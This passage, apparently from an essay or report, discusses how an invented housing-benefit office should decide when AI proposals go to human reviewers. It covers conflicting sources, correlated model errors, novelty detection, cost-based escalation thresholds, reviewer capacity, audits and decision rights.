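| Two sources | The rent form lists two people, but a hospital letter says the daughter will return | Compare the same fact across all documents |
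| Two rules | The regulations count a person who is absent for up to six months; an office circular says eight weeks | Apply both rules to the same facts and compare the results |
| Two models | One counts a month's overtime as regular pay and the other does not | Give each model the file separately and compare the proposals |
| A recommendation and a policy | The system proposes a cut during a hospital stay that the regulations protect | Check the proposal against the written rule in the workflow software |

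Sources conflict often enough to matter. *ConflictScore* (2026) cites a finding that for 25% of open-domain questions, which can be on any subject, the retrieved evidence is contradictory even when the question is clear. Comparing documents in pairs takes a lot of computing, since 20 documents make 190 pairs. *ConflictRAG* (2026) therefore uses a small classifier first, which settles 73% of the pairs, and sends the uncertain ones to a language model.

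A conflict between sources may also come from an error in the record rather than in the model. *The record is part of the task* (2026) reports an audit of 168 apparent mistakes by a model that classified technicians' notes. In 126 of them, the note did not match the transaction record that supplied the supposedly correct answer. The model was wrong in 35. Reviewers who receive a conflict should therefore be able to correct the record, or the same conflict will return at the household's next review.

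An order of precedence settles many conflicts between rules. *Think Before You Act* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) arranges an agent's rules in four layers, from global rules to rules for a particular situation, and requires each action to satisfy them all. It notes that in human organisations the higher rule prevails. In the invented office, the regulations would override the circular. Precedence can't settle a conflict between two rules of equal rank, so the case should go to somebody who has the authority to interpret them, and the answer should then apply to later cases as well.

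When a recommendation contradicts a policy, the software should escalate the case and keep the rejected proposal. Having the model revise the proposal until it passes would hide the conflict, and the accepted version might rest on the same misreading of the file.

### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

Disagreement between models is useful for finding errors. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) measures it by the probability a second model assigns to the words of the first model's answer. A low probability suggests an error, and it can be calculated without knowing the correct answer.

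In *ReviewMap* (2026), a panel of models classified 470 items from peer reviews of scientific papers. The panel's classification differed from the human one on 47 items, including 30 of the 69 on which the models disagreed with each other. Someone who checked only those 69, about a seventh of the total, would have found almost two-thirds of the differences. They would have missed the other 17, on which all the models agreed.

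Agreement between models would be strong evidence that they are right if they made their mistakes independently. Suppose two models each misread 5% of the invented office's files. If their errors were independent, both would misread the same file in about 0.25% of cases, or two or three a week. But if the second model misreads half of the files that the first misreads, both misread about 25 a week, and a rule that closes every case on which the models agree could let nearly all of those errors through.

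Different language models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on one set of questions and 42% on another, at least about double the baseline. More accurate models had more correlated errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

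Using a different supplier may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that models with the same developer or the same architecture tend to agree more on wrong answers. But *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which asked 15 models for numerical estimates, did not detect a difference in shared error between models of the same family and other models. The second model must also be good enough. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), top-tier reviewers from another family scored about 32% on a measure that penalizes both missed errors and false alarms. One form of review by the original model scored 28.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. Lightweight reviewers scored between 24% and 27%.

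An office should not assume that a stronger model can settle every disputed case. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026), a test on product data from online shops, sent 305 ambiguous items to people. The ordinary model would have been right on 39.7% of those items and the slower reasoning model on 33.8%. Each model was right on more than 75% of the remaining items.

*LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* (2026), an audit of German health insurers' websites, sensibly uses disagreement between models to queue cases for human review but does not let agreement close a case, since two models may share an error, lack the same source or have training data that ends too early.

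### Three kinds of novelty

A case is novel when it differs materially from those the office used to test the system. Good test results may not carry over to such a case. In *OODBench* (2026), one model that interprets images scored 86.7 on ordinary pictures but only 58.9 on the hardest unfamiliar ones.

Unusual inputs, changed populations and new kinds of question each need their own measurement. An unusual input is a single odd case, such as a couple who live on a houseboat and pay mooring fees instead of rent. In a changed population, each file may look normal while the mix is new, for example after a factory closes and hundreds of households report redundancy pay. An ordinary household can raise a new kind of question, such as whether a newly created hospital allowance counts as income.

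For an unusual input, the office can use a conformal p-value, which compares the new case with past ones. It first needs a score for how unusual a file is, such as its distance from the most similar earlier files in income, rent and household size. It then applies that score to past cases that it did not use to build the score. The formula, as *Calibrated Order-Randomized Rosenblatt Tests* (2026) gives it, is in words:

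*p* = (number of past cases at least as unusual as the new one + 1) / (number of past cases + 1)

Suppose the office has 99 past cases, and two of them look at least as unusual as the houseboat couple. Then *p* = (2 + 1) / (99 + 1) = 0.03.

The extra 1 counts the new case, which brings the total to 100. If the new case comes from the same population as the others, every place in the ranking is equally likely, so it has a 3% chance of being among the three most unusual. This doesn't mean that the couple's file has a 3% chance of being ordinary, or that the system has a 97% chance of getting it wrong. If the office escalated every case with a *p* of 0.03 or less, it would send an average of 30 of every 1,000 ordinary cases to the reviewers, which is a sixth of their capacity. With 99 past cases, *p* can't go below 0.01, so a limit below that would require more past cases.

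### When the novelty test fails

The calculation is valid only if the past cases and the new one are exchangeable. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) explains this informally as a symmetry in which no case is privileged. An ordinary new case must be as likely as any past case to take any place in the ranking. The assumption fails if rents have risen since the office collected the 99 cases, because ordinary new files will look unusual. It also fails if the office picked 99 easy cases or used the same cases to build the score. In these situations, 0.03 no longer corresponds to a false-alarm rate of 3%.

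This failure can itself be a signal. *Theoretical guarantees for change localization using conformal p-values* (2025) notes that the p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1 if the cases are exchangeable, and that an uneven spread can be expected if they are not. In a normal week of 1,000 reviews, about 100 should have a *p* of 0.10 or less. If 240 do, the population has probably changed, even though no single file is remarkable. The office should compare the week's reviews with far more than 99 past cases, since a small set could be unrepresentative by chance.

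Evenly spread p-values don't prove that nothing has changed. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) shows that they can remain evenly spread after a drastic change, even with a score based on full knowledge of the old population. An office can also alter the population by changing its own selection rules. HMRC's pilot covered absences in the previous 12 months, but its rollout went back five years. The share of investigated matches that turned out to be ineligible fell from 54% to 38%, although the National Audit Office warns that other changes make the two figures hard to compare.

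To detect a new kind of question, the office needs a list of the question types on which it has tested the system. A model or an officer assigns each case to one of these types or to "none of these", and "none of these" signals that the case should go to a person. The distance score would miss the hospital allowance, because income, rent and household size could all be typical.

Published results for a novelty detector can't replace a test on the office's own files, because accuracy can vary widely between datasets. *Human Texts Are Outliers* (2025) uses novelty detection to separate human from machine-written text. On texts from several newer models, the method scored 93.2 out of 100 on AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random pair of texts, one of each kind, correctly. But at the setting that caught 95% of the texts it was looking for, it raised a false alarm on 39.1% of the others.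 A detector with that rate would flag 391 of every 1,000 ordinary benefit cases, more than twice what the reviewers can handle. On a different set of texts, the same method made no mistakes.

### Why not ask the model how sure it is?

A single confidence figure would be much simpler than these checks, and it does contain some information. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), missing information lowered the model's stated confidence by about 4.8 points. After adjustment for the strength of the evidence, confidence was about five points higher on correct answers than on wrong ones.

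But five points is a small change to rely on, and other influences can change confidence more. In an exploratory analysis, *The Civilization Framework* (2026) reports that a false answer supplied in advance raised stated confidence from 45.5% to 69.2%, while accuracy rose only from 32.5% to 34.0%. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026), removing 67% of the video frames changed confidence by less than 6%. Confidence can even rise as evidence disappears. When *Evidence-Order Calibration for Selective Visual Reasoning under Progressive Loss of Question-Critical Evidence* (2026) covered up the important parts of images step by step, confidence increased at some step in 92% of the sequences.

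In an exploratory analysis in *The record is part of the task*, choosing cases for review by disagreement between two records of the same case caught more of the model's errors than choosing them by low confidence. This held at every review budget from 1% to 30% of the cases.

Better calibration would not remove the need for the other signals. When a model is calibrated, the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Such a model can be right in 95 of 100 similar cases and still fail to detect that this household's hospital letter never reached the file. Its confidence also does not show whether it has the authority to decide. Sarker therefore treats calibration as only one input, alongside the authority and freshness of the sources, whether they apply in the jurisdiction, and human validation.

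### The housing office's specifications

For each signal, the fictional office records what the software detects, where the information comes from, who receives the case, how long that person has, and what happens to the household in the meantime. The numerical limits are placeholders, since the right ones depend on how much harm errors cause and how much work reviews take.

| Signal | Observable | Data source | Recipient | Deadline | State while waiting |
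|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger: request for a person | The household ticks the box or asks by phone | Forms and call notes | The reviewer on duty | Two working days, then her deputy | Escalate; the last authorised payment continues |
| Evidence gap: departure not proven | The proposal relies on someone having left, but no valid document gives the date | Required-evidence list and document dates | A reviewer, who asks the household for proof | Two working days for the reviewer; one month for the household | Escalate; the last authorised payment continues |
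| Conflict: household members | Two documents give different members for the same month | The names and dates in each document, with page references | A reviewer with authority over household membership | Two working days, then her deputy | Escalate; the last authorised payment continues |
| Novelty: unusual file | *p* is 0.03 or less | Distance score and past cases | A reviewer who knows unusual tenancies | Two working days, then her deputy | Escalate; the last authorised payment continues |
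| Novelty: changed population | More than 200 of 1,000 cases have a *p* of 0.10 or less | Weekly count | The head | One working day | Changes of amount need human approval; unchanged benefits continue |

If the household doesn't reply within the month, the case returns to the reviewer, who might phone or allow more time. The software must not treat the silence as proof that the daughter left. The log should also record what raised the signal. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* separates cases where a model found the evidence insufficient from those where a validation rule overrode the model. Without that distinction, the head could not tell whether to correct the model or the rule.

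### Three cases that pass every check

Suppose a tenant submits a complete set of forged payslips. The required documents are present, recent and consistent with one another, and each claim in the summary has a source. A competent forger also makes them look ordinary, so the novelty test doesn't flag them. Telling the model to abstain when in doubt is unlikely to help. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* cites a study of small models in which that instruction worked well when evidence was missing but not when it was misleading.

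The office needs evidence that the tenant did not supply, such as the employer's report to the tax authority. It can require this evidence for large claims and check a random sample of the rest. A detector of machine-written text would be a poor substitute. *READER* (2026) reports that several trained detectors become much less accurate on text from unfamiliar sources. Honest tenants also use AI to write letters, and a forger can alter a payslip without it.

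That solution has its own weakness. Suppose an employer's payroll software counts a month's overtime twice, and the employer sends the same figure to the tax authority. The payslip and the tax record will then agree because both repeat the same mistake. A checker that compares the system's summary with these documents will also approve the summary, because it matches them. The office should therefore record where each fact originated and count origins instead of documents. If a disputed income figure has only one origin, a reviewer could ask for a bank statement or the record of hours worked. This would usually be too much work for undisputed incomes, so some of these errors will remain until the household notices them.

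In the last case, a law changed yesterday. A couple with two children and a normal rent submit a complete and truthful file. Their *p* is 0.60, and two models agree on the amount because both apply the rule in force on Monday. The signal has to come from the rules, because nothing in the file could reveal the problem. The office therefore needs to store each rule with the dates it applies and the outcomes that depend on it. When the text changes, the workflow software withdraws delegated approval for those outcomes until someone has tested the system against the new text. Escalating every affected case instead could fill the reviewers' 180 places within a day.

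Sarker proposes checking rules more often when they change frequently, matter more, affect more decisions or are harder to interpret. This is a good way to schedule reviews, but a weekly check can still leave a new amendment unnoticed for six days. Someone must therefore receive new laws as they are published and decide which rules they affect, the step that went wrong in Australia.

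## How strong a signal must be before a case is escalated

Almost every file in the invented housing-benefit office has some small irregularity, and the reviewers can't look at them all. The office therefore needs an escalation threshold, the signal value at which a case must go to a person. When the cost of a mistake can be measured in money, the office can set the threshold by comparing the cost of a review with the expected cost of leaving the case alone.

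### The basic rule

Suppose the system proposes a new amount for a household, and *p* is the probability that this amount is correct. A review costs *c* and a wrong amount costs *w*. Suppose for now that the reviewer is always right.

If the office escalates the case, it pays *c* and no mistake remains. If it accepts the proposal, it pays nothing when the amount is right and *w* when it is wrong. The chance of a wrong amount is 1 − *p*, so over many such cases the average cost of accepting is (1 − *p*) × *w*. Escalating is cheaper when

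*c* < (1 − *p*) × *w*

Dividing both sides by *w* and rearranging gives the rule:

escalate when *p* < 1 − *c*/*w*

In the invented office, a review costs €25 and a wrong amount costs €500, so the threshold is 1 − 25/500 = 0.95. At exactly 0.95, one proposal in 20 is wrong. Accepting 20 such proposals leads to one mistake, which costs €500, the same as reviewing all 20.

But the office's reviewers decide 4% of their cases wrongly. An escalated case therefore costs €25 for the review plus an average of €20 (4% of €500) for reviewers' mistakes, or €45 in total. Accepting a proposal costs more than that only if the chance of a mistake is above 45/500, or 9%, so the threshold falls to 0.91.

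In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) derives the same formula for a small AI model that can hand its work to a stronger one. If *q* is the probability that whoever receives the case gets it right, the threshold is *q* − *c*/*w*, or 0.96 − 0.05 = 0.91. A less reliable reviewer lowers the threshold because escalation does less good. The threshold cannot rise above 0.96, however serious a mistake would be, because a reviewer who is right 96% of the time would, on average, worsen a proposal that has a 97% chance of being right.

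The office can estimate *p* for each signal from its own records. Suppose 50 past files contained a conflict about who lived in the household, and the proposal was right in 40 of them. Then *p* is 0.80 and accepting such a proposal costs €100 on average, so the conflict justifies a review. If the proposal was right in 49 of 50 files with an unsigned rent form, accepting it costs €10 on average, so a clerk can ask for the signature without a reviewer.

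### From reading machines to learning to defer

This reasoning dates to Chow (1957), who was designing a machine that reads characters. He gave separate weights to errors, correct readings and rejections, in which the machine declines to name the character. The ability to decline is called a reject option, and the threshold that follows from the weights is called Chow's rule.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) concludes from the rule that the exact probability doesn't matter. If the threshold is 0.8, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. The office therefore needs good estimates near the threshold, but rough ones are enough elsewhere.

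*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of this research, separates two reasons to reject a case. A case can be ambiguous, so that even a well-trained model often misclassifies cases like it, or it can be unlike anything in the training data. Past error rates are a good guide to ambiguous cases but not to unfamiliar ones, such as a couple on a houseboat. The office has hardly any similar cases to count, so the novelty test needs its own limit.

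Chow's rule applies the same penalty to every rejection. Learning to defer, a later approach, also accounts for how well people handle each kind of case. *AI, Meet Human* (2024) describes training a system on the mistakes of both the machine and the human so that it learns which cases to leave to whom. The invented office could do something similar with a table. If its reviewers were wrong on 2% of income questions and 12% of questions about whether two people live as a couple, the thresholds would be 0.93 and 0.83. The threshold is lower for the harder question because a review improves those answers less.

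### Do language models follow the rule?

An office might prefer to tell the model what a review and a mistake cost and let it decide when to escalate a case. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, tested how eight language models from four families make this decision. They used records of real human decisions: whether hotel guests kept their bookings, whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers labelled a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a person rated higher. A fifth set, of moral dilemmas, was a secondary check.

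Each model first predicted the human decision and then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate. The prompt included a statistic showing how accurate a prediction would be, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju varied this accuracy to estimate the level at which a model escalated half of its cases, which they call its implicit threshold.

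The implicit thresholds ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to above 100% for two models. By the fitted line, those two would escalate more than half of their cases even with perfect accuracy. A model's size didn't predict its threshold. The smaller and larger Qwen3.5 models had thresholds of 56% and 81%, while GPT-5-nano's was 91%, far above that of the larger GPT-5-mini. Without instructions about costs, no threshold is right or wrong, but an office that replaced one of these models with another could end up with many times more escalations or almost none.

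DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also removed the statistic and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from its escalation rate. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and case type. Averages could hide large errors in these estimates. GPT-5-mini's averaged 80%, close to its true accuracy of 78%, but was up to 38 points too low on some loan applications and up to 27 points too high on some Wikipedia comments.

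The researchers then told two models that the penalty for a wrong answer was four times the penalty for an escalation, so a model should escalate when its chance of answering correctly is below 75%. The table gives the share of cases in which each model chose the option with the lower penalty.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither costs nor extra reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
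| Costs in the prompt | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Extra reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, worked much better. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained the Qwen model to read the accuracy figure from the prompt, calculate the expected cost and compare it with the cost of escalating. The model then chose correctly almost every time, even on the films, which they had left out of the training.

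This near-perfect result depended on the accuracy figure in the prompt. Without it, the share of correct choices fell to about 84%. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but with a made-up accuracy figure, typically between 75% and 85%. When a mistake was weighted four times as heavily as an escalation, which put the correct threshold in that range, the model chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time.

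Fine-tuning therefore solved only the easy part of the problem, because any workflow software can compare a number with 0.91 and will do so the same way after the next model update. The office still has to find out how often the proposals are right. The experiment was also limited to yes-or-no predictions with known costs, and it counted a prediction as correct if it matched the recorded human decision, so a model that copied a lender's prejudice would have been scored as accurate.

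### Probabilities that are too high

The rule gives the cheapest threshold only if the probabilities are calibrated. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant error in the probabilities moves the threshold by the same amount. If the system overstates every probability by six points, the office's threshold of 0.91 works like one of 0.85. The office then accepts some proposals with almost a 15% chance of being wrong, at an expected cost of nearly €75 each, to avoid reviews that cost €45. Shaikh reaches a similar conclusion from an upper bound on the excess cost, and argues that improving calibration matters more than refining the escalation rule.

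Errors are rarely constant in practice. According to *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000), Chow's single-threshold rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejected cases when the probabilities contain estimation errors, and separate thresholds for each class do better. The office could set one threshold for increases and another for cuts. Hendrickx and colleagues note that several thresholds need more data than one, which limits how finely a small office can divide its cases.

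Confident mistakes are the hardest to handle because no reasonable confidence threshold catches them. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) examines models that grade other models' answers. On one benchmark, its own grader was at least 90% confident in 1,155 judgments and got 24 of them wrong, but those 24 were 21% of all its errors. An office that escalates only judgments below 90% confidence would not have sent them to a person. To catch them, it would need a signal from outside the model, such as a missing document or a conflict between two records.

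### What a mistake costs, and to whom

The threshold depends at least as much on *w* as on the model. If the head of the office counted only the staff time for correcting a wrong amount, say €60, the threshold would fall from 0.91 to about 0.54. The office would then accept proposals that were wrong almost half the time and record a saving in its accounts.

*LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) prices mistakes in roughly this way for online content moderation. It calculates the cost of a review from the reviewer's time and wage, and the cost of a missed error from the business a company can expect to lose when dissatisfied customers leave. A review then costs about 64% as much as an error, so under the basic rule the company should accept any classification with more than a 36% chance of being right. This may be sensible accounting for the company, but it leaves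 out the harm to a person who sees a threat or loses a legitimate post. A housing office that used this method would put an even lower cost on errors, because its clients can't leave.

Reviews also have costs that *c* may not include. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) scores housing-benefit claims for the risk that the amount is wrong, and councils review the claims with high scores. In the pilot, two-thirds of high-risk claims had a wrong amount, according to Big Brother Watch's *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024). But over three years of real use, The Guardian reported, two-thirds of the flagged claims were legitimate. Officials spent about £4.4 million investigating more than 200,000 people for nothing.

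That is only about £22 per unnecessary check, so with one claim in three wrong, the reviews could still be worthwhile under the formula. At the invented office's prices, a claim with a one-in-three chance of a wrong amount has an expected cost of €167, far above the €45 cost of a review. But the £22 covers only the official's work, not the hours the claimant spends finding documents or the worry about losing the flat. If the invented office counted these at €50 per review, the threshold would fall from 0.91 to 0.81. This is less of a problem there, since a reviewer can often settle a case from the file without contacting the household.

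### Mistakes that come together

The figure of 0.91 assumes that a reviewer is wrong 4% of the time whether or not the system's proposal was right. Automation bias makes this unlikely if she reads the proposal first. Suppose she corrects only half of the wrong proposals and leaves all the correct ones alone. Reviewing a wrong proposal then saves €250 on average, half of the expected €500 loss, so a review is worth its €25 cost only when *p* is below 1 − 25/250, or 0.90. The threshold hardly moves, but each review prevents far fewer mistakes than the head expects. Having the reviewer form her own view before she reads the proposal would help more than changing the threshold.

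The same mistake can also affect many households. If the system misreads the rent form and underpays thousands of households by €4 a month, each loses at most €48 a year. With a *w* of €48 the threshold is 0.44, so the office would almost never review such a case, although a single reviewer who recalculated the rent could expose the mistake for all of them. The formula counts only the value of a review for the case reviewed and leaves out what the office learns about the others. The office therefore has a strong reason to review some cases that the thresholds don't select.

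### Benefit endings

The head has deliberately put no price on wrongly ending a benefit. If the price were set at €20,000 to cover an eviction, and reviewers never made mistakes, the threshold would be 1 − 25/20,000, or 0.99875, and the system could end a benefit by itself whenever it was 99.9% sure. With the real reviewers, the threshold cannot exceed 0.96, so under the formula, the system could end a benefit at 97% confidence even if an eviction cost a million euros.

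The head can reject both results, because the workflow's impact class requires a person to approve every ending, however confident the system is. The formula applies only to the choice among arrangements that the impact class permits. It also cannot override the fixed triggers. For example, a household that asks for a person gets one, even if the system is almost certainly right.

A supporter of the formula could object that giving officers the final say leads to worse decisions if the system is right 99% of the time and officers are right 96% of the time.

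Under human approval, the officer can only accept or refuse an ending the system proposes, whereas the objection treats her decision as replacing the system's. A wrong ending takes effect only if the system proposes it and she fails to notice the error. Without her, the 1% of proposals that are wrong would all take effect. If she missed 4% of them, 0.04% of all proposals would lead to a wrongful ending. Even if she missed 40%, the figure would be 0.4%. She will also refuse some justified endings, which costs the city money but does not cause any household to lose its home.

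Some endings also have no correct answer for *p* to measure. When the law leaves the choice to an official, as Australia's did after its amendment, a high score could at most predict what officials usually decide.

### 200 cases and 90 hours

The threshold determines how many cases qualify for review, but reviewers may not have time for them all. Suppose 200 of 1,000 cases qualify each week and each review takes 30 minutes. The reviews would take 100 hours, but the three reviewers have only 90 hours between them, so they finish 180 cases and the backlog grows by 20 households every week. The head can stop this in three ways, each of which burdens different people.

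She can add reviewers. The office needs ten more hours a week, which is a third of one reviewer's time and costs about €500. The city pays, and no household is worse off.

She can narrow the service by reviewing fewer households. If one review in five leads to an escalation, she has to postpone 100 reviews to avoid 20 escalations. Reviews of households whose circumstances rarely change probably lead to fewer escalations, so postponing only those, though it seems kinder, would mean postponing more reviews. If one in 20 leads to an escalation, she has to postpone 400. During the delay, underpaid households wait longer for the money they are owed, and overpaid households build up larger debts.

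Or she can lower the threshold until 20 fewer cases qualify. Suppose the proposals in the 20 cases closest to the threshold are right about 90% of the time. Without a review, about two of them will be wrong each week, compared with 0.8 after a review. The additional mistakes cost €600 a week and the office saves €500 in staff time, so the net loss is €100 a week. The loss is small because, near the threshold, reviewing a case costs almost the same as skipping the review. But the office keeps the €500, while the households that get a wrong amount, about 60 more a year, bear the weekly €600.

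If the city has the money, I would add reviewers. If it doesn't, openly raising the threshold for escalation is better than letting the queue grow, because the head then knows which cases go without a review and can tell the council.

Budgets often set the cut-off. DWP's *Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Initiative frequently asked questions* tells councils with fewer high-risk cases than expected for their funding to consider reviewing the claims with the next highest scores. This uses funded staff time, but it also means that whether a household faces a full review depends partly on how many riskier claims its council has that month.

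More recent escalation rules also account for how many cases are waiting for review. In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) argue that fixed thresholds are inefficient when the number of posts and the number of available reviewers keep changing. Their method sends a post to a person when the expected loss without a review outweighs the delay the review would add. They estimate that delay from the number of similar posts already waiting. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) prove that the optimal policy in their model has a threshold that depends on the backlog.

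Each escalated case also delays the cases behind it, so total waiting time grows faster than the queue. If reviewers finish one case per round and no new ones arrive, clearing 20 cases involves 210 rounds of waiting in total, while clearing 40 involves 820. When Saketos and colleagues tested their method on medical exam questions, taking the queue into account helped a great deal once experts fell behind, but brought no benefit when they finished each case before the next round. Their model assumes that the experts are always right.

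The office can add the delay to its own formula. If adding a case to the queue causes €10 of harm through delay, escalating costs €55 instead of €45, and the threshold falls to 0.89. A threshold that changed every hour would be hard to defend, because two identical households could get different treatment on the same day. The head could instead fix two values in advance, such as 0.91 in normal weeks and 0.89 when more than 40 cases are waiting, and record in the log which one applied.

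### Setting the threshold on past cases

The limit calculated from the prices is 0.91, but a system score of 0.91 may not mean that 91% of proposals with that score are right. To find out, the office has a careful officer decide past cases without seeing the system's proposals, then compares the two sets of answers. The outcomes in the old files are not good enough for this check, since an officer may have copied them from the system.

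Suppose the office does this for 400 cases in which the system proposed a new amount. All the figures in the table are invented.

| System's score | Cases | Wrong proposals | Expected cost of accepting one | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 or more | 200 | 3 (1.5%) | €7.50 | Accept |
| 0.95 to below 0.98 | 100 | 7 (7%) | €35 | Accept |
| 0.90 to below 0.95 | 60 | 9 (15%) | €75 | Escalate |
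| Below 0.90 | 40 | 12 (30%) | €150 | Escalate |

Escalating costs €45, so the office should escalate every proposal that scores below 0.95. With a limit of 0.91, it would have accepted many proposals from the third row.

The score can combine several signals. Bachar and colleagues train a small statistical model to predict whether the language model's answer is right, using the probabilities the language model gave to its possible answers, its stated confidence, and whether it marked the evidence or the policy as inconclusive. They choose the threshold on a fifth of the training data and test it on other cases. The separate test is important because a threshold will look better on the cases used to choose it than on new ones.

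The office also needs enough labelled cases. Seven wrong proposals out of 100 could by chance have been ten, which would put the second row above the 9% limit. *JEV-as-a-Judge* tested the effect of more data on a system that had to keep its error rate within a statistical bound. To stay within it, the system typically escalated 32% of its cases when it had 96 labelled cases. With 384, it escalated 13% and also made fewer errors. At half an hour per case, labelling 384 cases would take the invented office 192 hours, more than two weeks of all three reviewers' time. If the office saw a similar drop in escalations, it would recover that time within a few weeks.

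Even a careful test before launch can mislead, as the DWP's pilot did, so the office has to keep checking afterwards.

### Auditing the cases nobody reviewed

The office learns whether a proposal was right if the case is escalated and a reviewer decides it, but when the workflow accepts a proposal, nobody finds out unless the household complains. Saketos and colleagues explain how this can entrench a mistake. If a few lucky results make the system look reliable on one kind of case, the office stops escalating that kind and no longer gets the answers that would correct the estimate of its accuracy. Their algorithm therefore uses a deliberately low estimate until it has enough answers. Lykouris and Weng instead reserve a place in the review queue for a post that the system would learn most from having reviewed.

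A housing office can more simply review a random sample of the accepted cases. If it reviews 20 a week, this takes ten of the 90 hours and leaves room for only 160 escalated cases, so the head should include the audit when she calculates capacity.

A plain random sample finds few mistakes. In Jarmak's example, 20 of 1,000 items are defective, so a typical sample of 100 contains two, and missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. The office can sample more heavily from cases just above the threshold, but it then has to weight the results.

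For example, suppose the workflow accepts 840 cases a week, 120 of them just above the limit, and each week the office samples ten of these and ten of the other 720. After 13 weeks, it has found ten mistakes among 130 cases near the limit (7.7%) and two among 130 others (1.5%). Combining the two samples gives an error rate of 4.6%. Weighting each group by its share of accepted cases gives about 2.4%, or about 20 wrong decisions a week.

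The head can also use the group near the limit to test the threshold. If the threshold is right, slightly fewer than 9% of these proposals should be wrong. A result of 7.7% fits, but with only 130 cases the true figure could be between about 4% and 14%. She should wait for more cases before moving the threshold, unless the result is far from 9%.

### After a model change

Switching to a new model doesn't change the 0.91, which comes from the prices and the reviewers' error rate, but it can greatly change the score limit. The new model might give a score of 0.95 to proposals that are right 99% of the time, or to proposals that are right only 85% of the time. A related model isn't a safe guide, because DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found differences within the model families they tested.

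The office should therefore run its labelled past cases through the new version and rebuild the table before using the new scores for any decision. Until then, every changed amount needs human approval. Some of the old cases will have outdated answers because rents or regulations have changed, but the office can replace them with cases settled in the weekly audit. It should also log the model version with every score. Otherwise, an update that the supplier installs overnight could change the effective threshold, and the office would notice only when too few cases reached its reviewers.

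## Who holds each decision right, and who acts in their absence

The invented housing-benefit office sends a case to a reviewer when the system's score for the new amount is below 0.95. This helps only if the reviewer has the authority to settle the case and someone else has that authority when she is ill. The office therefore has to write down who holds each decision right, within what limits, and who uses it when the holder is away.

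### Owner, approver, reviewer and operator

The decision owner answers for a type of decision and sets its limits. In the invented office, this is the head, who chose the €50 limit on automatic changes. Sebastian and colleagues report that leaders at One New Zealand decided the company must never get a price wrong for a customer. The company uses that constraint to determine which customer service decisions need a person.

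An approver decides individual cases within the owner's limits. For example, an officer asked to approve ending a household's benefit can refuse, but she can't change the rule for the next household.

A reviewer usually only advises. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025) separates this role from the decision. Before an agency launches a high-impact use of AI, someone in the agency who took no part in developing it comments on the impact assessment. The agency must give these comments to the person who signs to accept the risk. The reviewer has no power to block the launch, but the signer can't later claim to have been unaware of the reviewer's concerns. The three reviewers in the invented office are approvers in terms of decision rights, despite their title, because they settle escalated cases.

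The operator runs the system, installs updates and repairs faults. The operator often has wider access than anyone else but has no right to decide any case.

### What RACI and RAPID charts leave out

Many organisations record roles in a RACI chart. Each row is a task, and the letters show who is responsible for doing it (R), who is accountable for it (A), whom to consult (C) and whom to inform (I). For ending a benefit, the officer might be R, the head A, the city's lawyer C and the payments department I.

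RAPID, a chart from the consultancy Bain & Company, comes closer than RACI to recording decision rights. Its letters stand for recommend, agree, perform, input and decide. The AI system would recommend ending the household's payments, the household would provide input, the lawyer would have to agree, the officer would decide and the payments department would perform. RACI doesn't separate deciding from doing, so the officer gets the same R whether she judges the household's case or only types in the result.

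RACI and RAPID charts both fit on one page, so people read them. But they give the officer the same letter for a €5 change as for an ending that could lead to eviction, and neither shows who acts when she is on leave. RACI also has no letter for the power to refuse. RAPID has a letter for people who must agree to a recommendation, but it doesn't show whether the decider can reject the recommendation without getting into trouble. An office can keep its chart as a summary if it records the limits, the deputy and the power to refuse elsewhere.

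### What the holder of a right needs

Article 26(2) of the EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign human oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For benefits systems, this duty starts in December 2027 with the other high-risk duties. The article doesn't list time or information. Both could reasonably count as support, but an office should check for them separately because they are the easiest to cut when the queue grows.

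Competence means that the person can answer this kind of question without the system. A reviewer who is excellent at calculating income may be poor at judging whether two people live as a couple. Training covers the particular system and the mistakes it tends to make, and OMB requires it to be specific to the system and how people use it. The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's directive required more training at higher impact levels. Level II required only documentation, Level III required staff to complete courses, and Level IV required recurring courses and a way for the department to verify that staff had taken them.

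In the invented office, time means half an hour for each case, information means the whole file, and authority means that a refusal takes effect without anyone else's consent. Having more of one doesn't make up for lacking another. For example, even an excellent reviewer with an extra hour can't consider a hospital letter that nobody has shown her.

### Blame without the power to refuse

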